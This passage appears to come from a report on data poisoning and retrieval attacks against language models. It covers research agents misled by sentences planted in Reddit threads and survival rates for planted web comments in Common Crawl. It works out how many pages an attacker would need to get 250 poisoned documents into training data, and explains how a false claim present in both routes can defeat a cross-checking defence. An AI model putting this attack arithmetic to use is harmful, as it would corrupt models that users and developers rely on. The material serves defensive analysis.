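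Time limits have no close equivalent for training data, because a developer can't set one sentence to expire from the finished model. The nearest substitute is to retrieve a current document when someone asks, but the answer then depends on that document and carries the risks of retrieved data.

### One page can enter both ways

A false grant notice on a public page can cause a retrieval system to give wrong answers this week, and a crawler can save the same page as training data for a model released next year. If the site's owner deletes the notice in between, the retrieval system may stop finding it, but the crawler's copy stays in the training data unless the developer removes it.

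Researchers have measured the two routes separately. For retrieval, Zhang and colleagues showed that sentences added to Reddit threads changed the reports of research agents. For training, Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would survive collection and filtering. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in open training datasets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. When they replaced those comments with planted ones, 71.9% survived the step that extracts the text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters:

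0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Most of those pages have no comments. An attacker who used only pages with comments would need about 6,300 successful posts, since about 4% of those posts would get into the data (0.719 × 0.055).

Both estimates are rough. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites, so they didn't measure how many posts moderators or spam filters would block. They tested only one set of filters, and private developers may use stricter ones. The target of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents, which are much longer than a typical comment. Planting a false fact would probably take more documents.

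Some content can reach a model through retrieval but not through training data. Graf and colleagues found that text in web advertisements doesn't reach the training data, because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load. An agent that opens the page in a full browser could still read that text.

A false claim that gets into both the training data and the retrieved data can weaken defences that check one against the other. TRIS, for example, can compare retrieved passages with the answer the model gives without documents. If the model had learned the false date of 15 May in training, its answer would match a planted passage giving that date, and the check could then discard the agency's own page for contradicting it.
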